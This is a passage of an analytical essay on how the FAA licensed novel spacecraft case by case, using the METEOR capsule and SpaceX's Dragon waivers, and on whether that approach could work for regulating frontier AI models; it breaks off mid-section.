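# Licensing new spacecraft case by case, and whether the method suits frontier AI

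## How spacecraft are licensed, and why the method is proposed for AI

In case-by-case licensing, an agency weighs each applicant's own safety evidence against a general safety goal, then approves or refuses that applicant alone. Agencies resort to this method when a technology is too new to have its own standard. Whether it works depends on whether a regulator can approve something new before anyone knows what the standard should be. The United States has been deciding this for private spacecraft, one vehicle at a time, since 1992, and has faced a version of the same question for the most capable AI models since June 2026.

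The central spacecraft case is the licence that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave SpaceX, a private rocket company, in November 2010 to bring its Dragon capsule back from orbit. It was the first commercial re-entry licence (*SpaceX Gets First Commercial Reentry License*), although Congress had authorised the agency in 1998 to issue one. No private company had yet returned a spacecraft from orbit, and no design rulebook existed for one.

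### What the space office protects

The FAA deals mostly with aircraft, but its Office of Commercial Space Transportation (AST) licenses private launches and re-entries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), a 1984 law requires AST to protect public safety, property, national security and foreign policy, and also to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" the industry it regulates.

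Both tasks affect individual decisions. The FAA may waive a requirement for an uncrewed mission if the waiver serves the public interest and doesn't endanger safety, national security or foreign policy interests. When it granted Dragon such a waiver, in *Waiver of Acceptable Mission Risk Restriction for Reentry and a Reentry Vehicle* (2010), the agency counted encouraging SpaceX's business towards the public interest. On paper, this benefit could not justify endangering safety, because the safety test was separate.

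AST's job is to protect people who are not taking part in the flight, meaning those on the ground, at sea and in other aircraft. The success of the mission is the operator's responsibility. A capsule that sinks with all its cargo in an empty stretch of ocean is a commercial disaster, but it may have posed no real risk to the people AST protects. Since 2004 Congress has barred the agency from writing safety rules for the people on board, a ban that the FAA expects to lapse in 2028. Until then, operators must tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying humans (FAA, *Commercial Space Transportation Activities*, 2023), and passengers sign a form accepting the risk.

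An airliner, by contrast, needs a certificate for its design, which the FAA grants after checking the design against detailed standards. When the agency wrote its first re-entry rules, several developers of reusable rockets wanted something similar, especially those who hoped to carry passengers. The agency turned them down in its *Commercial Space Transportation Reusable Launch Vehicle and Reentry Licensing Regulations* (2000). It argued that certification measures a design against standards "developed after years of flight history and experience", and the new vehicles were still being designed. The FAA expected to need several years of licensing before it could even propose standards for approving the vehicles.

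An application passes through five reviews:

- Policy: AST asks the Defense and State Departments, among others, whether the flight would harm national security, foreign policy or treaty obligations.
- Payload: AST checks what the vehicle will carry, including any hazardous materials and the plan for disposing of the payload.
- Safety: AST examines the applicant's safety organisation, its search for hazards and its estimate of the risk to the public.
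- Environment: AST assesses effects on air, water, wildlife and noise, though a proposal of July 2026, announced in the FAA's *LIFTOFF* (2026), would let it waive requirements of 13 federal laws for some licences.
- Insurance: AST calculates the maximum probable loss, meaning the largest damage that one could reasonably expect, and the applicant must show that it could pay, usually by buying insurance.

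The safety review is the most important part. By law, AST has 180 days to decide after accepting an application, and in September 2025 the FAA said its average over the previous two years was 93 days. That average slightly understates how long the process takes. The Congressional Research Service points out that the clock does not run during the compulsory consultations before an application, and that AST can stop it when information is missing.

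### Three ways to regulate

A prescriptive standard tells an applicant how to build, test, operate or calculate something. For example, the FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 420.25* (2000) requires anyone who wants to open a launch site with a flight path over populated land to estimate the danger by a method set out in an appendix to the rules. For guided expendable rockets, the FAA fixes the probability of failure at 0.10, and an applicant must use that figure even if its rocket has failed only once in fifty flights. Such a rule is easy to check, but it doesn't account for differences between individual rockets.

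A performance-based rule sets the required result and lets the applicant choose the method. For launches, the FAA allows an expected 100 casualties per million missions. This limit is in Part 450, which now governs all new launch and re-entry licences, as the FAA (2026) announced in March. The agency publishes advice on how to do the analysis, but the FAA's *AC 450.115 1B* describes its method as "one, but not the only, acceptable means" of meeting the requirement. An operator with a better model of how its rocket breaks up may use that model if it can persuade AST to accept it.

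The clearest example of case-by-case licensing is METEOR, a research capsule that AST's predecessor approved in 1995 using three safety criteria written for that one vehicle.

The three approaches differ mainly in how much the regulator has to know beforehand. A regulator that prescribes designs or methods must know which ones are safe. One that sets a performance limit needs only a result that somebody can measure. One that judges case by case can begin with even less knowledge, but it needs staff who can find the flaws in an unfamiliar safety analysis. This approach also has a drawback for applicants, who cannot tell from the rulebook how much evidence will be enough.

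Real licensing regimes mix case-by-case assessment with general rules. The FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation Reusable Launch Vehicle and Reentry Licensing Regulations* (1999), which preceded the rules of 2000, proposed assessing each vehicle's hazards and risk individually, because both depended heavily on its design and intended use. It also proposed certain operating restrictions that would apply to everyone.

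### Expected casualties

The FAA limits the expected number of casualties (Ec), which is the average number of deaths and serious injuries among the public per mission if the same mission flew many times. "The public" means everyone who has no part in operating the vehicle, so the crew does not count. Ec comes from analysis because any one type of rocket flies too rarely for its accident record to give reliable statistics.

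To find it, an analyst lists the ways in which the vehicle could fail and hurt someone, works out a figure for each, and adds the figures up:

Ec = sum, over all possible failures, of (probability × casualty area × population density)

The casualty area is the ground where the falling vehicle or its debris would kill or seriously injure a person. It has to allow for explosions, toxic materials and wreckage that slides after it lands. Multiplying this area by the population density gives the casualties to expect if that failure happens. Multiplying the result by the probability of the failure gives the casualties to expect from it overall.

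Suppose that a capsule has a 1% chance of failing and coming down in farmland with 100 people per square kilometre, and that its casualty area is 10 square metres. That area is 0.00001 square kilometres, so it would contain 0.001 people on average. Multiplying by the 1% chance of failure gives 0.00001 expected casualties per mission, or 10 per million missions.

Suppose another failure, ten times less likely, would drop the same capsule on a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre. It adds 0.001 × 0.00001 × 5,000, or 50 in a million. The total rises to 60 in a million, and most of it comes from the rarer event. An operator can therefore lower the figure by making the vehicle more reliable, making it land softly or moving the flight path. Expendable rockets score well largely because they fly over the sea and a destruct system blows them up if they stray.

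Population figures are easy to get and engineers can estimate casualty areas, but the probability of failure is harder to establish, especially for a vehicle that has never flown. In 1999 the FAA offered applicants a crude alternative, which was to assume that the vehicle will certainly fail. Under that assumption, the capsule in the example would meet a limit of 30 in a million only over land with no more than three people per square kilometre. Such pessimistic assumptions do not undermine the exercise, because the agency acknowledged that its aim was to show that the risk was below a threshold, not to find the true risk.

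The FAA took the threshold of 30 in a million from the US Air Force, which used it as guidance at its Cape Canaveral and Vandenberg launch ranges, and pointed to some forty years of launches without a casualty among the public. Kistler Aerospace, a company developing a reusable rocket, objected that a casualty criterion was unjustifiable, too subjective and bad for innovation, and that the agency should look at hardware and engineering instead. Kistler had a point about subjectivity, because estimating the failure probabilities of an unflown vehicle takes a lot of engineering judgement. But without the number, the agency would have had no common measure for vehicles that took off and landed in entirely different ways, and it kept the threshold.

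A limit on the risk from each mission does not cap the total risk from all missions. The FAA authorised a record 204 operations in fiscal year 2025. If every one of them had run right up to a limit of 100 in a million, the public could have expected one casualty about every 49 years at that rate. At the 507 operations that the FAA forecasts for 2036, the same limit would allow one about every 20 years.

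### The rules that Dragon did face

The rules of 2000 applied to Dragon, even though it was the first of its kind. They had three parts.

The FAA's approach to public safety had three parts. The first was a risk limit of 30 in a million, covering launch and return together. The second was a system safety process, which systematically identified hazards, their causes and ways to control them, then checked that the controls worked. The third was a set of operating restrictions. In 1999 the agency proposed four kinds: limits on flight over populated areas, monitoring of critical systems, a deliberate enabling step before re-entry, and a landing site large enough to cover the places where the vehicle was likely to come down. The FAA justified these restrictions by pointing to the weakness of the other two parts. It reasoned that without flight data, calculations alone could not show that the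 public was safe, and that when the chance of a failure is uncertain, it is sensible to limit the damage a failure can do.

These rules were binding enough that SpaceX needed relief from the risk limit after the FAA calculated a higher risk than the company had. A separate notice, the FAA's *Waiver of Autonomous Reentry Restriction for a Reentry Vehicle* (2010), addressed a restriction on autonomous re-entry. SpaceX had official guidance for the casualty calculation, since the FAA's *Expected Casualty Calculations for Commercial Space Launch and Re-Entry Missions* (2000) stayed in force until 2013.

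The rules set no design standards, such as how many parachutes SpaceX had to fit or how much spare propellant it had to carry. The company made those choices and then had to show, using a method it also chose, that the result was safe enough. During the rulemaking, one commenter had asked the FAA to grant every licence unless the agency could document a reason to think the re-entry unsafe. The FAA accepted that this would save applicants money and paperwork, but refused. It also rejected Kistler's suggestion that it bind itself to a list of requirements negotiated with each applicant, though it agreed to discuss beforehand what an application should contain.

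### Frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. A model can therefore drop out of the category without changing, because its successors have overtaken it. This turnover is one reason why settled standards are scarce. Developers replace their models long before anyone could gather the years of experience on which aircraft standards rest, and a system that writes software, answers medical questions and operates other programs has no single function to test. American regulators have not published such standards. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. It provides for a voluntary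 framework under which developers can give the government early access to such models, and it authorises no compulsory licence. The government finished the framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A further order and an accord with the industry followed on 29 September, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

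The FAA's method is attractive because it was built for this situation. The agency faced designs that differed widely, had no record of use and might change before anyone finished writing a standard for them, so it asked each developer for evidence and judged that. But it already had a definition of harm, a formula for adding harm up, and a limit that had been applied to launches for decades. The June order contains no counterpart to that limit of 30 in a million. Its threshold sorts models by what they can do, which determines which ones deserve a closer look but not how much risk from them would be acceptable.

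## METEOR, 1992 to 1995: safety criteria written for one vehicle

METEOR was the closest that AST's predecessor, the Office of Commercial Space Transportation, came to licensing with no standard at all. At the start of 1992 the office had no risk limit for re-entries and no clear power to license them, but a group of companies wanted to bring a capsule down from orbit in Utah. The office wrote three safety criteria for that vehicle alone, and in 1995 it waived the first because the vehicle could not meet it.

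The capsule belonged to COMET (Commercial Experiment Transporter), a programme that NASA financed through grants. It was meant to give researchers a cheap laboratory in near-weightlessness for about 30 days and then return some of their experiments. Space Industries of Houston built the capsule, and Westinghouse built the service module that would power and point it in orbit. EER Systems was to launch both on its new rocket, the Conestoga. The programme stopped in May 1994, when NASA declined to add to the grant. Nearly a year later, EER told the office that it had taken over everything, including the re-entry. The spacecraft was now called METEOR (Multiple Experiment to Earth Orbit and Return).

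The capsule was simple and weighed about 730 pounds (330 kilograms). Ronald Gress, who had led the review, later told an audience to imagine a small desk coming back to Earth (*2002 Commercial Space Transportation Lecture Series*, 2003). A turntable would spin the capsule to keep it steady, and a small solid-fuel motor would slow it until it fell out of orbit. Nobody could steer it after that, so its landing point would depend on how accurately the service module had pointed it and on when and for how long the motor fired.

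### A veto over the launch

The office first planned to license the re-entry separately, as a kind of launch from orbit back to Earth. The FAA later explained that one company would launch the capsule and another would bring it back a month later, and it seemed wrong to hold the first responsible for the second. But in September 1992, the chairman of the House Subcommittee on Space wrote to the office's director that the office had no explicit authority to license payloads. The chairman told the office to continue its safety review anyway and said the committee would seek legislation. Congress passed that legislation in 1998.

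In the meantime the office used a payload determination. The law already allowed it to stop the launch of an otherwise unlicensed payload if the launch would endanger the public or US national interests. EER had a licence to launch the Conestoga but could not use it for this mission without a favourable determination on METEOR, which gave the office strong control before lift-off. Gress said that the safety questions stayed exactly the same and only the legal mechanism changed.

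The change did remove the office's power to require insurance, which it could attach to a launch licence but not to a payload determination. The Department of Transportation's *Financial Responsibility for Reentry Vehicle Operations* (1995), a consultant's study for the office, concluded that the existing method for setting launch insurance would also suit re-entries. For METEOR, the office calculated a maximum probable loss, which Gress remembered as about $15 million, but EER did not have to insure against it.

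### The three criteria

The office published its criteria in March 1992 and invited comments. As far as Gress could recall, only the operator sent any. The Department of Transportation's *Commercial Space Transportation; Grant of Petition for Waiver of Safety Criterion* (1995) restated them for METEOR:

- Accuracy: the capsule could have at most a 3 in 1,000 chance of landing outside its designated site.
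- People near the site: the chance of any casualty within 100 miles of the site could be at most one in a million per mission, and also at most one in a million per year.
- Everyone else: the same limits applied beyond the 100 miles, and this criterion also covered property in orbit.

The office meant each criterion to address a different problem. The accuracy criterion covered anything that might make the capsule miss its target after re-entry had begun normally. The limit for people near the site mattered most if an error pushed the capsule off its planned path, and the office also thought these people would feel more exposed than others. The limit for everyone else covered a major failure that would bring the capsule down more or less at random.

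The office set the accuracy criterion partly for safety, but it also wanted accurate, uneventful landings "to foster public acceptance of commercial space transportation", which is a reason to avoid even a harmless miss.

The yearly limits were stricter than they look because they applied to all flights in a year combined. Space Industries planned three COMET flights, and if all three had flown in the same year, they would have shared a single allowance of one in a million in each zone. The criteria for one small capsule therefore capped total risk, which the FAA's present per-mission limit does not do.

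### One in a million, and 30 in a million

According to Gress, the office based the first number on the principle that a re-entry should expose the public to no more than the background risk of ordinary life. After some research, it settled on one in a million, which seemed "as good a number as any" and was easy to defend. In its formal explanation, the Department of Transportation cited comparable levels in other safety regimes, such as the Environmental Protection Agency's. Keese and Barton report in *Risk Assessment and Its Application to Flight Safety Analysis* that Sandia National Laboratories, which carries out weapons research for the US government, had also long used one in a million as the highest acceptable chance of a casualty among people not taking part in its hazardous tests.

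The Air Force's limit of 30 in a million, which the FAA later adopted, also came from a comparison with everyday risk. Gress had heard that the Air Force did not want its launches to put people near a range at greater risk than aircraft flying overhead did. It estimated the risk from aircraft at 30 in a million, and the figure became standard practice.

METEOR's limit applied to the probability that anyone would be hurt, while the Air Force's applied to expected casualties, which also depend on how many people would be hurt. Suppose an accident has a one in a million chance of happening and would injure 30 people. The probability of any casualty is one in a million and the expected casualties are 30 in a million, so the vehicle just passes both tests. If the same accident would injure only one person, the expected casualties are one in a million, a thirtieth of what the Air Force would have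 accepted.

METEOR was much closer to the second case. The capsule was the size of a small desk and carried no hazardous materials, so an accident would rarely have hurt more than one person. Even if METEOR had used its full allowance in both zones, its expected casualties would have been about two in a million.

FAA launch rules still use the figure of one in a million, but less strictly. According to a 2014 presentation by the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, it limits the risk to any individual, including whoever is in the most dangerous spot. METEOR's criteria applied it to the total risk across a whole population. A mission that exposes each of 1,000 people to a one-in-a-million risk produces about one casualty per thousand missions, far more than METEOR's criteria allowed.

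In the office's review after the project ended, Gress reported that the criteria now seemed stricter than necessary. By then it was clear that the ranges were using a limit of 30 in a million. He still thought there had been good reasons for caution. The capsule was to be the first commercial one to land in the United States, so it would get a lot of scrutiny, and the reviewers might have overlooked something. The second reason is better, because a risk estimate includes only the failures somebody has thought of. Keeping their total very low leaves some room for the rest, though nobody could say how much was enough.

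A regulator of AI models could choose a limit in the same way, because nothing about starting from background risk is specific to spacecraft. Showing that a particular product meets the limit is harder.

### The vehicle and its operation

In the original programme, one company could design the capsule and another operate it. Gress compared this to an aircraft manufacturer and an airline. The office divided its review accordingly, and METEOR needed two approvals. For the vehicle safety approval, the applicant had to show that the complete system could operate safely. For the operations review approval, it had to show that its staff and procedures were adequate.

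The vehicle review covered design, engineering analysis, testing, manufacturing and assembly. The applicant could choose its own method for assessing hazards and risk, starting with a list of the systems whose failure could hurt the public. Customers bore the risk of a failed experiment, which the review considered only if it could also disturb the re-entry.

Reviewers then examined the critical systems in detail. They wanted both calculations and tests to show that the service module could point the capsule within very narrow tolerances, because a pointing error could move the landing by hundreds of miles. They accepted the company's calculation of how thick the heat-resistant coating had to be on each part of the capsule. But when they asked how the company would know it had applied that thickness, the company had to devise a check.

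The analysis also changed the design. The company discovered that a spinning capsule would wobble as it entered the atmosphere, as the office's separate analyses had already shown, and added weighted cables that would fly outwards and slow the spin. Testing was less satisfactory because the company tended not to write test plans. Without an agreed definition of a pass, the two sides could draw different conclusions from the same result, so the office sent people to all the major tests.

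The operations review assessed whether EER could bring the capsule down on command from a single control centre, which could communicate with the spacecraft only when it passed overhead. On one pass, controllers would check the vehicle's health and load a timed sequence of commands. On the next pass, they would check its health again and send a separate command to enable the sequence. Re-entry would not begin without that command.

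The aim also depended on knowing exactly where the spacecraft was when the motor fired. The office found that an error of 100 metres in the spacecraft's estimated altitude would shift the landing point by about a kilometre. US Space Command, the military organisation that tracked objects in orbit, was reluctant to give its data to a company it did not know, and worried about what would happen if somebody transposed two digits. The office persuaded it to share the data, and also to track an object already in a similar orbit to measure how accurate the data were and how quickly they went out of date. EER could then use those error figures in its own analysis.

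EER planned two or three rehearsals at most but soon realised this was too few. Gress was heartened, because the office had come to the same conclusion. He thought the team ended up doing five, seven or more.

The two reviews worked well together. If the designers found that the capsule behaved badly under certain conditions, they could promise that nobody would fly it then, and the office would make sure the operator's procedures included that promise. Having two separate reviews also saved work when NASA, which had become the direct customer, moved the landing site from Utah to the Atlantic. Because the office already knew what the capsule could do, it only had to confirm that the new site was within those capabilities and redo the risk analysis for a different population.

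AI has a similar division of labour, since one company may develop a model that many others use. But METEOR had one operator and one landing to plan for. An operations review for a widely available model would have to cover uses that nobody has rehearsed.

### The applicant would have preferred specifications

The company was free to decide how to meet the criteria, but Gress had the impression that it would rather have received design specifications, because its engineers knew how to build to a stated limit. To meet a performance criterion, they had to work out how every possible fault would affect the probability of a casualty. They had little experience of this, and the office spent a lot of time teaching them.

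In 1992 the office had defended its approach by arguing that performance criteria would leave companies free to innovate and would keep costs down. It tried to protect that freedom during the review too. Criticisms had to go through the division manager before they reached the applicant, because a company might take a reviewer's casual suggestion as an order. The company could choose a system that pointed the capsule only to within one and a half degrees, and the office would object only if the resulting spread of landing points broke one of the criteria.

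This freedom is most useful to a company that can afford the analysis, so the applicant's preference was reasonable. But the office could not write good specifications. The obvious model was Mercury, NASA's first crewed capsule, which had a very similar shape, but METEOR was made of different materials and was originally meant to enter the atmosphere spinning. Gress pointed out that the resemblance did not guarantee METEOR would fly like Mercury.

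### Why METEOR failed the accuracy test

The office estimated the chance of a normal re-entry, with every system performing as designed, at about 97.2%. Gress, who gave this figure from memory, attributed most of the remaining 2.8% to failures of the motor (about 1%), the structure, including the heat protection (about 1%), and the system for stopping the spin (somewhat less).

The criterion allowed the capsule to miss its site in only 0.3% of missions. Even a good solid-fuel motor, one that works 99 times out of 100, fails more than three times as often as that. METEOR could have complied only if the capsule had still landed inside the site in about eight out of every nine abnormal re-entries.

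On 1 May 1995 EER asked the office to drop the accuracy criterion, partly because reliability was difficult to demonstrate for a vehicle that had never flown. EER had a point, since an operator would need about 1,000 landings in a row without a miss to show by flying alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a miss is no more than 3 in 1,000. The Department of Transportation replied that EER had misunderstood performance-based criteria, and that an applicant could estimate the reliability of the whole vehicle from analysis and from tests of its parts. The office had done this to reach its estimate of 97.2%, which was too low to meet the criterion.

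EER's other, stronger argument was that the two casualty limits already protected the public and the accuracy criterion added nothing. By similar logic, the National Academies' *Risk Management Approaches to Safety* would let a federal launch range drop an old safety requirement if the range can meet its risk standard without it.

The office disagreed, because it had designed the criteria to reinforce each other. If a vehicle only just met the casualty limits, good accuracy would add some protection. But the office accepted that accuracy matters more for some vehicles than for others. A large capsule full of explosives must not miss, especially near a city, whereas a tiny one with nothing dangerous on board could land almost anywhere with little risk.

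### The waiver

The office therefore asked what would happen if METEOR missed. It assumed for its calculations that the parachute would not open, and considered failures of increasing severity.

A minor fault would shift or enlarge the area where the capsule might come down, but the capsule would still land within 100 miles of the site. The site was a rectangle of ocean, about 18 by 87 nautical miles, centred some 85 miles off the coast of Virginia. Most of the surrounding zone was also water, and the rest was sparsely populated.

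After a major failure, such as a badly misaligned burn, the capsule would come down somewhere along the path of its last orbit. The office calculated that this danger area was about 20 miles wide and extended about 3,000 miles beyond the landing site, mostly over open ocean. If the error were any larger, the capsule would stay in space for more than one orbit, and its return would no longer count as an intentional re-entry under the office's definition. The office checked that case anyway and found the debris would pose less risk than the large satellites and rocket stages that already fell back to Earth.

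The company also estimated casualties at slightly more than 5 in 10 million, about half the limit of one in a million. The office's estimate was about 7 in 100 million, or about a fourteenth of the limit. The company's figure was higher because it deliberately made the pessimistic assumption that the capsule would always come down in Virginia. Gress saw nothing wrong with this, since the company could meet the limit without paying for a more refined analysis.

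In July 1995 the office waived the accuracy criterion. The Department of Transportation gave as its reasons the ocean landing, the capsule's small size, the absence of hazardous materials and the way the vehicle was likely to behave if something went wrong. It imposed two conditions:

- EER had to carry out a plan for informing the affected public about the re-entry, including its estimated time and place.
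- EER had to have an emergency plan for notifying local officials and recovering the capsule if it landed outside the site.

When the office waived the accuracy criterion, it kept the limits on casualties, which protected people most directly. That makes the waiver less suspicious, even though the applicant had failed the criterion and the office had originally said that the vehicle would have to satisfy all three. The waiver was less convincing on public acceptance, the accuracy criterion's other purpose, because a warning can make a miss less surprising but does not make the capsule more likely to land where EER said it would.

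The office limited the decision to METEOR. Space Industries had also filed a petition before COMET stopped, and the office declined to say whether a waiver would have been right for COMET or for any other vehicle. Some of METEOR's advantage came from moving the landing site from Utah to the Atlantic, because a vehicle that missed the Utah site would have come down on land.

This reasoning would be hard to apply to a frontier AI model. The office could tolerate an inaccurate capsule because it knew roughly where the capsule would go and who lived there. The developer of a widely available model cannot identify the people a failure might affect in the same way.

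### The re-entry that never happened

The office issued its favourable determination in August 1995, and the Conestoga first flew on 23 October, from Wallops Island, Virginia. Furniss reported in *Flight International* that the rocket exploded 45 seconds after launch and destroyed METEOR. According to The Virginian-Pilot, a regional newspaper, 14 experiments were on board, and the rocket and its support services had cost $20 million. EER's early explanation, reported in the newspaper's *Faulty Signal in Conestoga Caused Rocket to Self-Destruct* (1995), was that a bad internal signal had apparently triggered the rocket's self-destruct system.

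The accident happened during launch, so it is no evidence of whether the office had judged the capsule correctly. One successful landing would also have been little evidence, because METEOR would probably have landed safely on its first attempt even if the real chance of a normal re-entry had been only 80%, instead of the estimated 97.2%.

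## Dragon, 2010: the FAA's recalculation and two waivers

The Commercial Space Act of 1998 had added re-entries to the FAA's power over launches, so when SpaceX wanted to bring Dragon back from orbit, the agency did not have to rely on a veto over payloads, as its predecessor had with METEOR. When the Act passed, Lockheed Martin was developing VentureStar, a commercial successor to the space shuttle that would reach orbit in a single stage, and NASA had agreed to invest about $1 billion (*SpaceX Gets First Commercial Reentry License*). The FAA expected most early applicants to fly reusable vehicles like it, and relatively few to fly capsules.

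The Act defined re-entry as "purposefully" returning a vehicle from orbit or outer space, or attempting to. The vehicle also had to be designed to return substantially intact. Dragon's return met both conditions. In 1997, a tank from a Delta II rocket had landed nearly intact in a Texas field. Its return would not have needed a licence, because nobody had designed the tank to survive or decided to bring it down.

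The FAA's re-entry rules took effect in November 2000. Part 431 covered reusable launch vehicles and Part 435 covered other re-entry vehicles. Dragon fell under Part 435 because it was a capsule that rode into orbit on a separate rocket, SpaceX's Falcon 9. But the main safety requirements in Part 435 came from Part 431, so SpaceX still had to meet the risk limit, run a system safety process and observe the operating restrictions. It also needed approval for the re-entry before launch. The agency had ruled out a "wait and see" approach, in which it would decide once the vehicle was in orbit.

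SpaceX turned out to need waivers of the combined risk limit of 30 in a million and of the rule that a re-entry could begin only on the operator's command. The FAA had defended both rules against industry objections ten years earlier.

### One limit for launch and return

In 1999 the FAA considered allowing a public risk of 30 in a million for launch and another 30 in a million for re-entry. It calculated that a vehicle using both allowances in full would pose a risk of almost 60 in a million, nearly double the limit for launching the same payload on an expendable rocket. The agency was reluctant to put the public at more risk just so that companies could reach orbit more cheaply. It proposed a single limit for the whole mission and let applicants divide it between the two phases as they liked.

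Several companies objected to a combined limit on the risk from launch and re-entry. TGV Rockets wanted two limits of 30 in a million. United Space Alliance was particularly concerned about missions with a long interval between launch and re-entry. Kistler argued that once a vehicle has reached orbit, its launch has evidently hurt nobody, so adding the two risks is a mathematical abstraction with no bearing on safety.

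The FAA had to decide before launch, when the public still faced both risks, so their sum was the right figure to use. Kistler was right about a decision made in orbit, when nothing can change the launch. The FAA kept the single limit in its final rules.

In its 1999 proposal, however, the FAA acknowledged that it might be appropriate to consider launch and re-entry risks separately if different operators ran the two phases, or if "intervening events or time" made the re-entry risk sufficiently independent of the launch risk.

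### SpaceX's 21 and the FAA's 47

Dragon's first flight was a demonstration for NASA, which was about to retire the space shuttle and wanted private companies to supply the International Space Station. NASA had already ordered 12 cargo flights from SpaceX for $1.6 billion (Clark, 2010, *FAA issues first commercial re-entry license to SpaceX*). Dragon would circle the Earth one to three times at an altitude of about 150 miles (240 kilometres) while SpaceX tested the spacecraft's systems. It would then fire its thrusters to slow down and descend by parachute into the Pacific off southern California.

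SpaceX calculated that launch and re-entry together carried a risk of 21 in a million, so it believed that it complied with the limit. The FAA made its own calculation and arrived at 47 in a million:

| Part of the mission | Expected casualties per million missions |
|---|---|
| Launch of the Falcon 9 | 19 |
| Normal re-entry of Dragon | 7 |
| Failed attempt at re-entry | 21 |
| Total | 47 |

The FAA's total was more than twice the company's and more than one and a half times the limit. The agency did not publish a breakdown of SpaceX's figure, and reported only that the company had calculated the risk "in a different manner". But its own breakdown shows which part was decisive. Launch and a normal re-entry add up to 26 in a million, which is within the limit. The mission exceeded it only when the FAA added the risk of a failed attempt, in which Dragon would begin its return but come down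 somewhere at random. (The agency did not count a capsule that simply stopped working on reaching orbit, because the law covers only deliberate re-entries.)

The disagreement had a clear consequence because both sides had estimated the same quantity and could compare it with a limit. If a regulator of AI models repeated a developer's tests and got a worse result, the two could still argue about whether the difference mattered. Without an agreed limit on risk, the worse result alone would not show that the developer needed a waiver.

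### The health check in orbit

The FAA used the opening it had left in 1999 to waive the limit. It pointed out that Dragon and the Falcon 9 were different vehicles, and that SpaceX would check Dragon's condition between launch and re-entry. Ground controllers would examine the capsule's propellant, power and avionics (electronic systems). They would command Dragon to re-enter if it passed, or send a command that disabled re-entry and left it in orbit if it failed.

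SpaceX would therefore make a new decision about re-entry after the launch. The FAA concluded that this made the two risks independent enough to consider separately. Calculated separately, the launch risk was 19 in a million and the re-entry risk was 28 in a million, both below 30.

The FAA had changed only how it applied the limit. The vehicle was the same, and the agency still put the total risk at 47 in a million.

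The argument from independence is weak, because expected casualties add up the same way whether or not two events are connected. In 1999, the FAA explicitly assumed that launch and re-entry were independent when it calculated that separate limits would allow almost 60 in a million, and it still rejected separate limits as a general rule.

The health check might well reduce the risk by stopping a faulty capsule from attempting to return. But that benefit belongs in the re-entry estimate, as a lower probability of a failed attempt, and the FAA did not say whether its figure of 28 already included it. If it did, the agency counted the check in SpaceX's favor twice, first by lowering the estimate and then by allowing a second limit. If it did not, the true risk was lower than 28, and the FAA could have said by how much.

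The exception was also broad enough to let almost any capsule launched on a separate rocket claim two limits. SpaceX operated both vehicles and the flight would last only a few hours, so only the health check, as an intervening event, could justify separate limits. But the rules of 2000 already required anyone returning a vehicle from orbit to check its critical systems before sending the command. The FAA later waived the combined limit for other missions.

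The small size of the risk is a better defence of the waiver. The FAA allowed 17 in a million more than the limit, or one additional casualty in about 59,000 such missions, and SpaceX was asking to fly only one mission. The law required the agency to find that the waiver would not jeopardise public safety, not to show that the mission met the limit in some other form. The FAA could therefore have argued directly that 47 in a million was acceptable for a single demonstration. This would have been more straightforward, though the next applicant would then have wanted to know how far above 30 in a million the agency would go.

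Even when the FAA judged re-entry separately, Dragon's estimated risk was 28 in a million, only 2 in a million below the limit. A 10% higher estimate for a failed attempt would have used up that margin. The company and the agency had just produced estimates for the whole mission that differed by a factor of more than two. Because the capsule had never flown, nobody could be confident that the re-entry risk was really 28 in a million and not, say, 35.

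The FAA's public-interest reasons also included the shuttle's retirement and NASA's plan to rely on private companies to resupply the station. The agency identified no national security or foreign policy problems.

An AI regulator could face a similar argument about separate limits. A developer might use a new model internally, then offer it to selected customers, and finally release it to everyone, with tests between the stages. Those tests would be worthwhile because each would give the developer a chance to stop. But if the regulator allowed a full quota of risk for every stage that followed a test, a developer could raise its total permitted risk by adding stages.

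### Re-entry without a command

SpaceX's other waiver concerned what Dragon should do if it lost contact with the ground. The 2000 rules required an operator to verify that the vehicle was fit to return and then send a command enabling it to do so.

Kistler had complained that this requirement for human involvement amounted to a design standard, and other companies had argued that automatic systems could be just as reliable. One commenter said that adding a person also created new ways to fail. The FAA accepted that automatic systems might prove equally good, but it worried about how they would react to a "nearly infinite number of system failure combinations". It also admitted that a command did not guarantee success. A Chinese capsule had once fired its motor on command and on time while pointing about 90 degrees off the planned direction. It went into a different orbit and fell to Earth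 about two and a half years later.

Lockheed Martin had suggested letting a vehicle return unless the operator sent a command to stop it. The FAA refused because, for example, a vehicle that lost communications might begin re-entry before anyone could check its critical systems.

In 2010 SpaceX asked for permission to let Dragon return in this situation. Normally, the capsule would stay in orbit until controllers sent the command, then wait until it reached the right point to begin its braking burn. Controllers could still disable the re-entry if something went wrong or they needed more time. But Dragon also checked its own condition continuously. If it lost contact and passed this check, it would return to the planned landing site by itself.

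SpaceX initially thought that it did not need a waiver for Dragon to re-enter autonomously after losing contact. The rule prohibited a vehicle from starting re-entry autonomously "under nominal circumstances", and losing contact is not nominal. The FAA (2010) replied that it had written the rule to ensure human control, as its 1999 explanation had made clear. The wording also gave the FAA some support, because the rule required the operator to issue an enabling command, with no exception for lost contact.

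The agency required a command so that the operator would have a chance to find faults before re-entry. It argued that SpaceX's plan served this purpose because both the controllers and the capsule would check for faults. This argument is not very convincing when contact is lost, which is the situation the waiver covered. The controllers either would not receive Dragon's request to re-enter or could not send their reply. They might know that the capsule was faulty and still be unable to stop it, so safety would depend on Dragon's own check.

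That fairly narrow check was designed to reproduce the controllers' decisions about failures that develop over time, which for Dragon meant running out of power or propellant. In 1999 the FAA had also wanted someone to confirm that the airspace was clear, the landing site was secure and the weather was suitable, and had pointed out that a vehicle's automatic systems would not verify these conditions. The FAA did not discuss them again in the waiver.

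### Leaving Dragon in orbit or letting it try

The FAA's stronger argument was that refusing permission would be more dangerous. In 1999 it had described the command requirement as "fail-safe", because a vehicle that did not receive the command would remain in orbit. But Dragon's orbit would gradually decay until the capsule fell to Earth at random.

The FAA therefore compared the expected casualties from leaving Dragon in orbit with those from letting it try to return. In both cases, the FAA assumed that the capsule had lost contact, it failed to get rid of its propellant, and its parachutes did not open, so that it exploded on impact.

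For a capsule left in orbit, the calculation went like this:

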